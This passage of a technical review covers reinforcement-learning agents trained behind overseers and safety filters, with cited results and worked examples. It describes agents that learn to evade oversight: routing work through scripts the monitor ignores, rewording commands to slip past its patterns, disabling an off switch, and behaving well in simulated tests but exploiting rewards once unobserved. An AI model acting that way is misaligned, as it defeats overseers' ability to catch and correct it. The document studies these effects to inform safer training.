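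The executed action can give a correct update if the algorithm uses the probability that the policy and overseer together execute it. In the two-action example, this probability is 1 for every θ, so its gradient is zero, as with the proposed-action record. For a safety filter that moves commands to the nearest safe one, this combined probability usually has no simple formula. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that the update is unbiased if it instead combines the estimated value of the executed action with the log-probability of the proposed one. An on-policy learner therefore still needs the proposed action, even when its developer thinks of the overseer as part of the policy.

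### The 2023 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four records on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone steady as it moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times. Two were versions of PPO, a widely used on-policy method, and the other three, TD3, DQN and SAC, are off-policy.

The differences between the records were clearer in the drone task. The table gives the share of steps on which an overseer that replaced each unsafe action with a random safe one still had to change the action after training.

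| Algorithm | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, separate options (on-policy) | 2% | 0% | 82% | 32% |
| PPO, continuous commands (on-policy) | 23% | 10% | 86% | 41% |
| TD3 (off-policy) | 12% | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| DQN (off-policy) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| SAC (off-policy) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Recording the executed action badly damaged both versions of PPO but made little difference to the off-policy algorithms, as one would expect from the gradient formula. The overseer kept every run safe, so a developer who counted only accidents would have missed the damage.

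Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions on the drone task, averaged over the five algorithms. Recording the executed action did relatively better when the overseer replaced commands with the nearest safe one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that random replacement changes actions more, so the policy is less likely to have chosen the new action itself. They recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only for off-policy methods. They also warn that a penalty could fail in other settings if the agent finds an unintended way to avoid it.

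These were small control problems in which each action was a few numbers. The pendulum problem was easy enough that most configurations ended with almost no interventions, so it provides little evidence about which record is best.

### What later work adds

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why the proposed-action record can slow learning even though it is unbiased. The overseer turns many proposals into the same executed action, so they all get the same result, a problem the paper calls action aliasing. With the filter that limits steering to 30 degrees, proposals of 31 and 45 degrees both become 30 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell from the reward that 31 was nearly right.

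A penalty that grows with the size of the change gives the agent the hint. If the penalty is the square of the difference, it is 1 for a proposal of 31 and 225 for a proposal of 45. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, got their best results with this kind of penalty. They trained controllers for a small drone in simulation and tested them on a real one. A controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once they switched the filter on, while one trained with the filter and the penalty flew more smoothly.

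Markgraf and colleagues also compared treating the overseer as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. The best achievable reward is the same either way, and for one common family of on-policy algorithms, so are the updates. The approaches differ for algorithms that learn a single best action for each situation instead of a probability for each action. For these, treating the overseer as part of the policy requires computing how each executed action depends on the proposed one. This made training take 3 to 12 times as long, and without further changes the results were often worse. Executed shell commands don't depend smoothly on proposed ones, so this computation isn't possible for them, and treating the overseer as part of the environment is probably the only practical approach for language-model agents.

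Penalizing the agent for corrections helped in most of the tests, but it slightly hurt the on-policy algorithm in a navigation task where the shortest path ran close to obstacles. An agent penalized for every correction may stay further from the limit than necessary.

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more serious effect of aliasing. If the filter gives most proposals the same outcome early in training, the critic, a model that estimates how much reward each action will lead to, rates them all equally. The policy then has no direction to improve in, and training stalls. A penalty that grows with distance restores a direction, but when the critic learned from executed actions on a pole-balancing task, 1 run in 10 still stalled even with the penalty.

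Training under a filter doesn't have to produce a worse final agent, though the agent may still depend on the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't lower the performance an agent eventually reaches, and its experiments support this.

When an overseer rewrites shell commands, there is no good measure of the distance between the proposed command and the executed one. A developer may have to use a constant penalty, which doesn't reflect how close the agent's command was. The agent also learns to avoid whatever the overseer flags, including harmless actions. If 19 in 20 interventions are mistakes, as with one of the airline checks described earlier, most penalties will push the agent away from correct behavior. Penalties also teach the policy where the overseer makes changes, even if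 no message during the task mentions them. The agent may then behave better, or it may learn to evade the overseer.

### Learning from the executed action

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that an off-policy learner can treat the overseer as an expert and learn from its actions. Such a learner estimates an action's value from its results, regardless of who chose it. In the two-action example, the learner would correctly find that the safe action is worth 1.

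However, the learner would have no records of the dangerous action, so its estimate for that action would never change from its starting value. Suppose that value is 0 and the safe action earns −1. The learner will keep choosing the dangerous action, and the overseer will replace it every time.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) addresses this gap for teams of robots that must avoid collisions. The log keeps both the proposed and the executed commands, but the policy learns only from the executed ones. The algorithm estimates how much better each executed command was than the average for its situation, then trains the policy to imitate the executed commands, giving the better ones more weight. It never evaluates a command that isn't in the log.

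The log also contains few near-collisions, because the filter prevents them. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore make up such situations, run the filter on each one, and train the policy on the filter's outputs, so no robot has to come close to colliding.

In tests without a filter, the policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, although some that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes. SAC, an ordinary off-policy method, collided in 98% of episodes after training with the filter in place. Off-policy learning alone is therefore not enough if the agent will later work without its overseer.

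The same approach might suit a coding agent. A developer could invent situations where the agent is likely to propose a dangerous command, ask the overseer for the right one, and train the agent on it. This would work only where the overseer can supply a good command, and LEANGUARD's search found a repair for only about 5% of denials.

### Why action masking avoids the mismatch

With action masking, the developer has only one action to record, because the agent's proposed action is always the one that runs. The training algorithm still has to use the probabilities the agent actually chose from.

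*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) illustrates this with four equally likely actions. The agent picks the first and earns a reward of 1. The mask removes the third action by setting its score to a large negative number before the scores are converted to probabilities, so the other three each have probability ⅓.

| Probabilities used for the update | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (masked) | Action 4 |
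|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, as sampled | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Unmasked | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Masking gives a valid policy gradient. For each action, the mask either leaves the score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities form an ordinary differentiable policy, and the policy gradient theorem applies.

If the agent chooses its action with the mask but the update ignores the mask, the result is the same error as recording the executed action. In the two-action example, the masked agent always picks the safe action, so an update that uses the unmasked probabilities is r × ½ every time, as before.

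Huang and Ontañón tested both versions in a simplified strategy game where the agent had to gather resources on maps of four sizes. With correct masking, agents solved the task on every map after 9% to 18% of the training time. With the mismatched update, agents still learned, but their policy changed far more abruptly between updates, and they needed 49% of the training time on the largest map.

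They also tested penalizing invalid actions instead of masking them. The best penalty worked on the smallest map, but agents gathered almost nothing on the three larger ones. This result probably overstates the problem for a rewriting overseer, because an invalid action in the game achieved nothing, whereas a rewritten action can still make progress and earn reward. But it suggests that penalties work poorly when most of an agent's proposals are unacceptable.

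If a tool has a fixed list of permitted values, the software that samples a language model's text can mask out all other values. The training software then has to apply the same mask when it computes probabilities.

### The text the model wrote and the call that ran

A language model's action is a string of tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of each token's log-probability given everything before it. An overseer usually changes the call after the model has written it, so the mismatch is between the sampled text and the executed call.

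Suppose a coding agent writes `git commit --no-verify -m "fix"` and the overseer removes the flag. The project's checks run and pass, and the task earns a reward of 1. No experiment cited here trained a language model on such rewrites, so the advice below is inferred from the gradient formula and the results above. A developer who wants to keep every training option open would store the following items for the turn.

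| Item | In the example | What training needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| The context that the model read | The task and history, unedited | Computing the probability of the model's text |
| The text that the model sampled, with its token probabilities | The command with `--no-verify` | The on-policy update |
| The call that ran | The command without the flag | Deciding on a penalty, or a target for imitation |
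| The result | The report of a successful commit | The reward and the next situation |

If the developer trains on the sampled text without penalizing `--no-verify`, training doesn't discourage the model from writing the flag, because it has no effect on the reward. Some updates may even make the flag more likely, because when the reward arrives only at the end of a task, the algorithm often gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit.

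If the developer replaces the model's command with the executed one in the training data, the update uses text that the model didn't sample. PPO's built-in safeguard, which limits how far the probability of a recorded action can move from its old value, is unlikely to detect the swap. If the training software computes the old value after the swap, the ratio of new to old probability starts at 1, as it would for text the model wrote.

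Editing the log before training causes a further mismatch. After an execution-side rewrite, the model wrote its later turns while reading a history that contained `--no-verify`. If the developer also removes the flag from the log, the training software will compute the probabilities of those turns from a context the model never had. After a history rewrite, the context should contain the changed command because that is what the model read, but the update should treat that command as text from someone else, like a prefill.

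### Fine-tuning on logs

Developers also train models by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example text, such as logs of earlier sessions. This method uses no reward, so the sign problem does not arise, and the executed action is usually the better target. With that target, the model learns to write the command that ran.

Logs from execution-side rewrites contain the proposed command instead of the executed one, as Claude Code's log did for the searches that RTK rewrote. A model trained on such a log will imitate the proposed command. If the developer also trains it to predict tool results, it will learn a false rule about what the command does, for example that `ls /tmp/test.txt` prints `/tmp/sandbox/test.txt`.

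Selecting only successful sessions makes this worse. If a bad command runs as written, it may ruin the session, and the developer would then discard the log. If the overseer corrects the command, the session may succeed, and the log, which still contains the bad command, stays in the training set. More bad commands therefore pass the selection as the overseer's corrections improve.

Replacing the model's command with the executed one corrects the training target but leaves the reasoning written for the original command. For example, the model may have written that it would skip the checks, but the edited log then shows a command that runs them. Training on many such examples could teach the model to write reasoning that doesn't match its actions. To avoid this, a developer can leave that reasoning out of the example or have a model write new reasoning for the command that ran.

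### Importance weights and when they fail

Reinforcement learning on language models already has a mismatch even without an overseer. An inference engine samples the text, and a separate program, the trainer, computes the updates. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens because they calculate in different orders, which changes how numbers are rounded. The inference engine may also be running an older version of the model.

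The standard correction multiplies each update by an importance weight, π(a | s)/μ(a | s), which is the trainer's probability for the text divided by the sampler's. If a text has probability 0.3 under the trainer's policy and 0.2 under the sampler's, the weight is 1.5. This compensates for the sampler producing the text less often than the trainer's policy would.

The weights become unstable for long texts because the ratios for single tokens multiply. If the trainer's probability is just 1% higher for each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and that one response dominates the update. Developers therefore often cap large weights or discard the responses that have them. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that such measures sometimes only postpone a collapse in training, and recommends adjusting the learning rate instead. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement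 Learning* (Killian, 2026) shows mathematically that the error of exact weights depends on a quantity with no upper limit. A cap bounds that quantity but introduces a bias that depends on how much it cuts off.

One warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative. If nine responses have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 9, the effective size is 18²/90 = 3.6 out of 10. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured this for the part of the mismatch that comes from an outdated sampler. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, weighting failed at the step where the effective size fell below half the number of samples. They also found that a correction that works for outdated samplers can fail for rounding differences, and vice versa,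 so they handle the two separately.

An overseer's rewrites are a different problem, and weighting the executed commands can't solve it. To weight a command, the developer needs the total probability that it would run, counting every proposal the overseer would have turned into it. Suppose the overseer strips `--no-verify` from commits. If the model writes a plain commit 10% of the time and adds `--no-verify` 60% of the time, a plain commit runs 70% of the time, and its weight is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. The sum is short when the overseer strips only one flag, but if the overseer is a model that rewrites commands freely, nobody can list all the proposals that would lead to the same command.

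Even exact weights can't replace results that nobody observed. In the two-action example, the safe action has a probability of ½ under the policy and 1 under the overseer, so its weight is ½ and the average update is ½ × 1 × ½ = 0.25. Without an overseer, the average update would be 2.75. The other 2.5 comes from the dangerous action, which never runs and so has no record to weight. If the safe action earned −1, the weighted update would be −0.25, which would push the agent toward the dangerous action even though the weights are exact.

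Without a baseline, leaving rewritten turns out of the update gives the same numbers, so it is not a neutral alternative. Half the records disappear, and the remaining half contribute ½ × r × ½, which is 0.25 for a reward of 1 and −0.25 for a reward of −1. The sampled text came from the policy, so it needs no correction for the overseer. Weights are needed only for the ordinary differences between sampler and trainer.

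## What a trained agent learns to do about its overseer

Training can teach an agent to avoid its overseer, ignore it or depend on it. Keeping the rewrites silent doesn't prevent this, because the rewards still come from the actions that were carried out. What the agent learns depends on the training algorithm and on whether the developer records the agent's original action or the overseer's replacement. The evidence comes from small simulated problems.

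### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example of how an overseer's interventions can unintentionally change what an agent learns to do. A warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch a box from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains someone shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so the trip earns nothing. A trip outside is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

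An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns, in the long run, the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. To achieve this, Orseau and Armstrong don't treat an interruption as an event in the agent's world. They switch the agent to another policy for a while, so the learning algorithm treats the interrupting action as the agent's own choice. The probability of action a in situation s becomes

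θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s).

Here π_INT is the policy that takes over during an interruption, I(s) is 1 if the situation calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. In training terms, this is the executed-action record. It also resembles a history rewrite, because the agent's record contains an action the agent didn't choose.

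Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa, a related on-policy method, needs a simple modification to be safely interruptible. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at the same time.

### The modified-action decision process

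Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, built a more general model, which covers rewriting as well as interruption. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of situations S, a set of actions A, the probability P_S(s′ | s, a) of each next situation, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Langlois and Everitt add one more item,

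P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that action a runs in situation s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. If nobody interferes, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s).

The model separates the policy as written, π, from the policy as executed, which P_A gives. For example, if a coding agent's written policy adds `--no-verify` to 60% of commits and the overseer always strips the flag, the executed policy never uses it.

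P_A depends on the agent's whole policy, not just on the action it has proposed. The model can therefore represent an overseer that tests the agent on another task, or reads the internal activations of the agent's neural network, before deciding which action to execute. The model also covers action masking, worn-out motors and random noise.

An agent that loses reward when an overseer changes its actions can respond in two ways, and Langlois and Everitt define an incentive for each. With an adversarial state incentive, training favors policies that steer toward situations where the overseer changes less, for example by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off switch. With an adversarial policy incentive, training favors policies that the overseer will leave alone in the current situation. The agent might choose actions that don't trigger a constraint, or its network might come to look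 harmless to an overseer that inspects it.

A coding agent could avoid having its actions changed by moving its work into Python scripts that the "/tmp" callback doesn't read, or by wording a command so that the overseer's pattern fails to match it. But simply proposing a safe command also avoids a change, so "adversarial" is a strong word for what may be ordinary compliance. The agent has an incentive to avoid the change, and whether it does so by behaving well or by evading the overseer depends on which is easier to find.

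This kind of evasion has happened in training. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained action filter.

### How the training objective decides

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows if action a runs in situation s. Apart from occasional random exploration, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning the estimates settle where

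Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)].

E is the average over possible next situations s′, and the maximum is over all actions a′. P_A does not appear in the equation, so the solution is the same with or without an overseer. The agent learns the policy that would be best if the overseer never rewrote its actions.

Sarsa uses the next action instead of the best one:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

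With an overseer, the next action a′ could be either an action drawn from the policy as written or the action that ran. Virtual Sarsa uses the first, and Langlois and Everitt prove that it ends with the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the second, so its estimates include what the overseer will do at later steps, but the agent still picks its current action as if that action will run. Langlois and Everitt also give a case where the equations of empirical Sarsa have no solution.

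A developer can also skip these estimates and search directly for the policy that earns the most reward. Evolution strategies do this by trying random variations of a policy and favoring those that score well. They use only the total reward, so they account for anything the overseer does that affects it.

| Method | Accounts for changes to the current action | Accounts for changes at later steps | Incentive |
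|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Neither |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | Neither |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes | To steer toward less oversight |
| Direct reward maximization | Yes | Yes | Both |

The difference between off-policy and on-policy learning can't explain why Q-learning ignores an overseer's changes to its actions while Sarsa responds to them. Leike and colleagues, who had earlier seen both behaviors, suspected that it did, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and also ignores the changes.

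### An overseer that tests the agent in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory in a tiny environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. It can then complete the task, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort.

| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| In simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
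| For real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

When the agent reaches the real task, the overseer runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the overseer replaces the agent's real action with "abort". Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each algorithm produced the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
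|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| (What the developer wanted) | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

The Q-learning agent keeps trying to exploit even though the overseer catches it nearly every time. Whenever the overseer substitutes "abort", the −3 reward is recorded for aborting, so the agent's estimate for exploiting stays at 3. At the first step, the agent therefore values the real task at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 and the simulated one at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Training made this agent worse, since it had started with the policy the developer wanted because of how it broke ties.

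Empirical Sarsa also keeps its estimate of 3 for exploiting the real task. But its estimate for choosing that task is about −2.6, because it is based on the actions that actually ran there, mostly "abort". Its estimate for choosing the simulated task is about 0.6, so the agent chooses that one, where nobody checks it.

Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, though they needed far more training data. Under this policy, the agent completes the task in simulation, which satisfies the overseer, and then exploits the flaw in the reward once it is outside the simulation. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until it reaches a setting with higher stakes. They consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because those agents make the flaw obvious to the overseer.

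### The off switch and the whisky

Two grid worlds from Leike and colleagues show that ignoring the overseer isn't always the right behavior. In the first, an overseer may stop the agent on the way to its goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the second, there is a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but in the version Langlois and Everitt used, a random action then replaces the agent's own 90% of the time. A good agent would neither press the button nor drink the whisky.

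| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Each algorithm got one of the two wrong. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off switch alone but doesn't account for the harm of whisky, while one that takes the changes into account avoids the whisky but tampers with the off switch. The off-switch result for virtual Sarsa is less certain than the others because individual runs alternated between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate probably caused this.

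A developer who uses Q-learning can get the right behavior in both cases by choosing which action to record. For the off switch, the developer should record the executed action, so that the agent ignores the interruptions. For the whisky, the developer should record the proposed action. The agent then treats whatever changed its action as part of the environment, and learns that after drinking, trying to step toward the goal often takes it somewhere else.

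This method works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the current situation. It wouldn't work for the overseer in Simulation-Oversight, which reacts to what the policy would do in a different situation.

The advice for on-policy training was to record the proposed action and subtract a penalty for each change. By the same reasoning, this can push the agent toward actions the overseer doesn't check. Suppose a coding agent can do a job with a Bash command or a Python script. The Bash command would earn a reward of 1, but the overseer's change spoils the result, so it earns 0. The script is slower and earns 0.8, and the overseer doesn't check it. If the proposed actions are recorded, the agent learns that Bash earns 0 and switches to scripts. A penalty of 0.5 per change would lower the reward for Bash to −0.5, giving the agent even more reason to switch.

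With Q-learning, recording the executed actions would avoid the incentive to switch to scripts, but doing so badly biased the on-policy methods. The better remedy is to make the overseer check scripts too, so that the agent gains nothing by switching.

### Why every action has to run now and then

The proof that Q-learning ignores an overseer requires every action to run infinitely often in every situation, a condition that a good overseer violates. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent can't guarantee this by exploring at random, because the condition applies to the actions that run, not the ones the agent proposes. A perfect overseer never lets a dangerous action run, so the agent never tests its estimate of that action's value, as in the two-action example.

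In Simulation-Oversight, the condition held only because the overseer was imperfect. During training, the agent acted at random 10% of the time, including when the overseer simulated it. About 1 in 15 simulations therefore didn't show the exploit, and the agent's real action could run.

Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by keeping θ below 1, so that some interruptions don't take effect, and letting it approach 1 over time. In one of their schedules, on the nth visit to a situation the agent explores with probability 1/√n and the interruption fails with probability 1/√n. If there are two actions, random exploration picks the dangerous one half the time. It then runs with probability

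½ × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/(2n).

The sum ½ + ¼ + ⅙ + … grows without limit, so the dangerous action will always run again, though less and less often. It runs about five times over the first 10,000 visits to a single situation. Five runs are acceptable in a simulation, but not if the action deletes a company's database.

Recording the proposed action removes the difficulty, because the agent can keep proposing every action no matter how strict the overseer is. But the environment the agent learns about then includes the overseer.

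### Agents that need their overseer

An agent relies on its overseer if it behaves safely or succeeds only while the overseer is there. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) measured this reliance. Run-time assurance is an aerospace term for an overseer that replaces unsafe commands. The researchers trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations, to balance a pendulum or to dock one simulated spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions. The docking craft had to obey a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 meters per second at 100 meters away to about half that at the end. After training, the researchers froze each policy and tested it with the overseer on and off.

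The clearest case of reliance on the overseer came from PPO agents in two-dimensional docking. Their overseer simulated a backup controller and switched to it at the last moment. The agents docked in 92% of tests with the overseer on and 34% with it off. When training penalized each intervention, they docked in 73% of tests with the overseer and 46% without it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with the overseer (89%) and without it (92%), and on the pendulum no agents of this kind showed reliance. Within a configuration, only some seeds produced reliant agents.

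An agent's success rate can also fail to show how much it relies on its overseer. The next table covers PPO agents in two-dimensional docking with a different overseer, which used a safe region its designers had defined in advance.

| Training | Docked, overseer on | Docked, overseer off | Steps over a speed limit, overseer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
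| No overseer, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1 of 759 |
| Overseer, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Overseer, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Overseer, executed action recorded | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The agents in the third row docked almost as well without their overseer, but they broke a speed limit on two thirds of their steps, a larger share than agents that had never had an overseer or a penalty. The overseer had kept them within the limits throughout training, and nothing in their reward had taught them to do it themselves. A penalty of 0.001 per intervention, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, almost eliminated the speeding. The last row fits the earlier finding that recording executed actions damages PPO.

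Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the most effective training used a penalty for violations and no overseer. If accidents during training are unacceptable, they favor an overseer with a penalty for interventions, but they left open how large the penalty should be. They found that agents trained with PPO relied on the overseer more often than agents trained with the off-policy method SAC. That comparison is weak, because SAC rarely learned to dock under any conditions.

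### When the overseer will stay

Reliance matters less if the same overseer will always be present. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* gives the conditions under which training behind a filter doesn't reduce performance. The filter must replace every unsafe action with a safe one and leave every safe action unchanged. An action is safe if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. Under these conditions, the best policy for the filtered environment, run behind the same filter, gets as much long-run reward as the best policy that never acts unsafely.

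The guarantee applies to the policy and filter together, not to the policy alone. In the two-action example, a policy that proposes only the dangerous action earns 1 at every step with the overseer in place, so it is optimal in the theorem's sense. Without the overseer, it earns −10 at every step.

The paper also reports tests with a simulated car on two tasks, with five random seeds. A filter that simulated the consequences of each action allowed no violations during training, and the trained policies matched or beat two standard methods. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either standard method did.

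In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) show how much a policy can gain by adapting to its filter. They trained policies with PPO on the task reward alone, recording the proposed action and applying no penalty. On a task where a simulated car circles within walls, the policy scored 19.20 behind its filter with no violations. When they stopped training it through the filter, its score behind the filter fell to 8.96. The gap is large, though each score is an average over only three training runs.

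The experiments didn't test the trained policies with the filter off, but one task suggests that a policy would break its safety limit without it. In that task, a point on a line had to stay within 1 unit of the center, but the reward was highest 2 units away. Only the filter stopped the policy from going there, because the reward gave it no reason to stop by itself.

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) studied agents that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication but make a machine harder to keep stable. If the overseer predicts trouble, it replaces the agent's choices with a standard controller's command and the shortest wait. The agent receives a penalty and a signal that the overseer stepped in, so the rewrite isn't silent.

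With the override and the penalty disabled, the average wait was shorter by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 on three simulated machines. The researchers appear to have trained the compared agents separately. If so, the result shows that the overseer helped the agents learn, not that an agent got worse when it lost its overseer.

Their intervention rates are better evidence of how much an agent relies on its overseer. In one variant, the agent controlled a pendulum but had to wait 0.4 seconds between commands, and the overseer's backup controller took over on 80.6% of steps. Another agent, which flew a simulated quadcopter, never triggered the overseer, even when the quadcopter's mass differed by 30% from its mass in training. Removing the overseer would therefore have changed nothing in those conditions.

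Low intervention rates don't always carry over to new conditions. Another agent, which balanced a pole on a cart, triggered the overseer on about 0.04% of steps in normal tests. When the mass was 30% lower, the rate rose to almost 14%.

### Testing an agent without its overseer

The test Hamilton and colleagues used is simple to adapt. A developer freezes the trained agent, gives it the same tasks with and without the overseer, and compares the results. The tasks have to run in a simulation or another place where the agent can do no lasting harm. For a coding agent, that could be a disposable virtual machine with copied files, fake passwords and no access to outside systems.

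The spacecraft results suggest that the developer should count violations as well as completed tasks, because the docking rate alone did not reveal the speeding. They also suggest testing more than one training run, since reliance varied with the random seed, and comparing the agent with one that never had an overseer, to see whether training with an overseer taught it any caution. The cart example is a reason to repeat the test in conditions that differ from training.

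Counting interventions while the overseer is on takes less work than testing the agent with it off, but it can't replace that test unless the count is zero. Once the overseer changes one action, the agent reaches situations that it wouldn't have reached alone, so the count doesn't predict how often the agent would break a limit without the overseer. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained with the overseer but without a penalty needed 242 interventions per run with the overseer on, and broke a limit on 155 steps with it off.

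The agent might also behave differently in simulation than in real use. Evolution strategies produced such an agent in Simulation-Oversight because the overseer's simulated test affected the reward. A developer can reduce this risk by making the test resemble real work and keeping its results out of training. Using the results to choose which versions of the agent to keep still selects for this behavior, but more weakly.

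### What carries over to language models

None of these training experiments used a language model. Studies of language-model agents behind overseers have mostly looked at how an already trained model reacts during a task, such as how often it repeats a refused call. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), for example, interrupted web-browsing agents partway through a task to add to the request, revise it or withdraw part of it. Agents based on six strong models often carried on with outdated assumptions. This shows that the agents have trouble adjusting to an intervention, but not what they would learn if their training included many interventions.

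The proofs by Langlois and Everitt cover algorithms that keep a separate estimate for every pair of situation and action and that encounter each pair many times, so they don't transfer directly to language models. A language model's situation is a long text that it may never see again, and developers usually train such models with policy gradients.

Langlois and Everitt tested one policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a problem with three options that earned 1, 0 and −1. The overseer tended to run whichever options the policy gave a low probability. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best option and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies put most of the probability on the worst option, so the overseer usually ran the best one, and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the options worth 1 and 0 and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left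 it to later work to explain why REINFORCE behaved differently from the other methods.

If the overseer looks only at the proposed action and the training records contain proposed actions, the gradient formula implies that the agent should learn over time to take the overseer into account, as direct reward maximization does. But the formula has no term for an overseer that reacts to the policy's behavior elsewhere, so ordinary policy-gradient training wouldn't push an agent to look good in a simulated test unless the test itself earned a reward.

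How likely a language model is to learn evasion also depends on whether it happens to discover a way to do it. Training can reinforce a detour through a Python script only if the model tries it and gets more reward than it would from the direct route. A capable coding agent will often try a second route when the first gives a strange result, so such a discovery is plausible.

Reliance is more likely to carry over to language models, because the agent doesn't have to discover anything. The overseer only has to correct bad commands without penalizing the agent, as in the earlier `--no-verify` example. But unlike the simulated spacecraft, a language model has read about what `rm -r` does and doesn't need to delete anything to find out, so it may avoid some dangerous commands whatever its overseer does. It isn't known how much of that caution would survive long training with an overseer that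 rewrites its commands, but a developer can study this with the same on-and-off test.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. This would stop an agent from disabling the overseer, as in the off-switch world, but not from moving its work to a route the overseer doesn't check.

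## Whether agents notice that an action was changed

Agents notice some changes to their actions, but they rarely mention them unless someone asks. No published experiment appears to have silently rewritten an agent's commands on purpose and measured whether the agent noticed. The nearest evidence on execution-side rewrites comes from tools that return wrong values, and the nearest evidence on history rewrites comes from studies that insert text into a model's own turns.

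The two kinds of rewrite leave different clues. If the overseer strips `--no-verify` from a commit with an execution-side rewrite, the output includes results from checks that the agent had asked Git to skip, so the agent can notice the mismatch. After a history rewrite, the output matches the plain `git commit` in the history. The only clue is that the model wouldn't have written that command, and this clue is stronger if its preceding reasoning includes a plan to skip the checks. Some rewrites leave no clue, such as adding a 30-second time limit to a command that finishes in two seconds.

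### Results that don't fit the call

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. In most trials one tool call went wrong. In some of these the tool returned an error, and in others the call took effect normally but the agent read a false value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. An execution-side rewrite instead gives the agent a true report of an action it didn't choose, but in both cases the result doesn't match the call.

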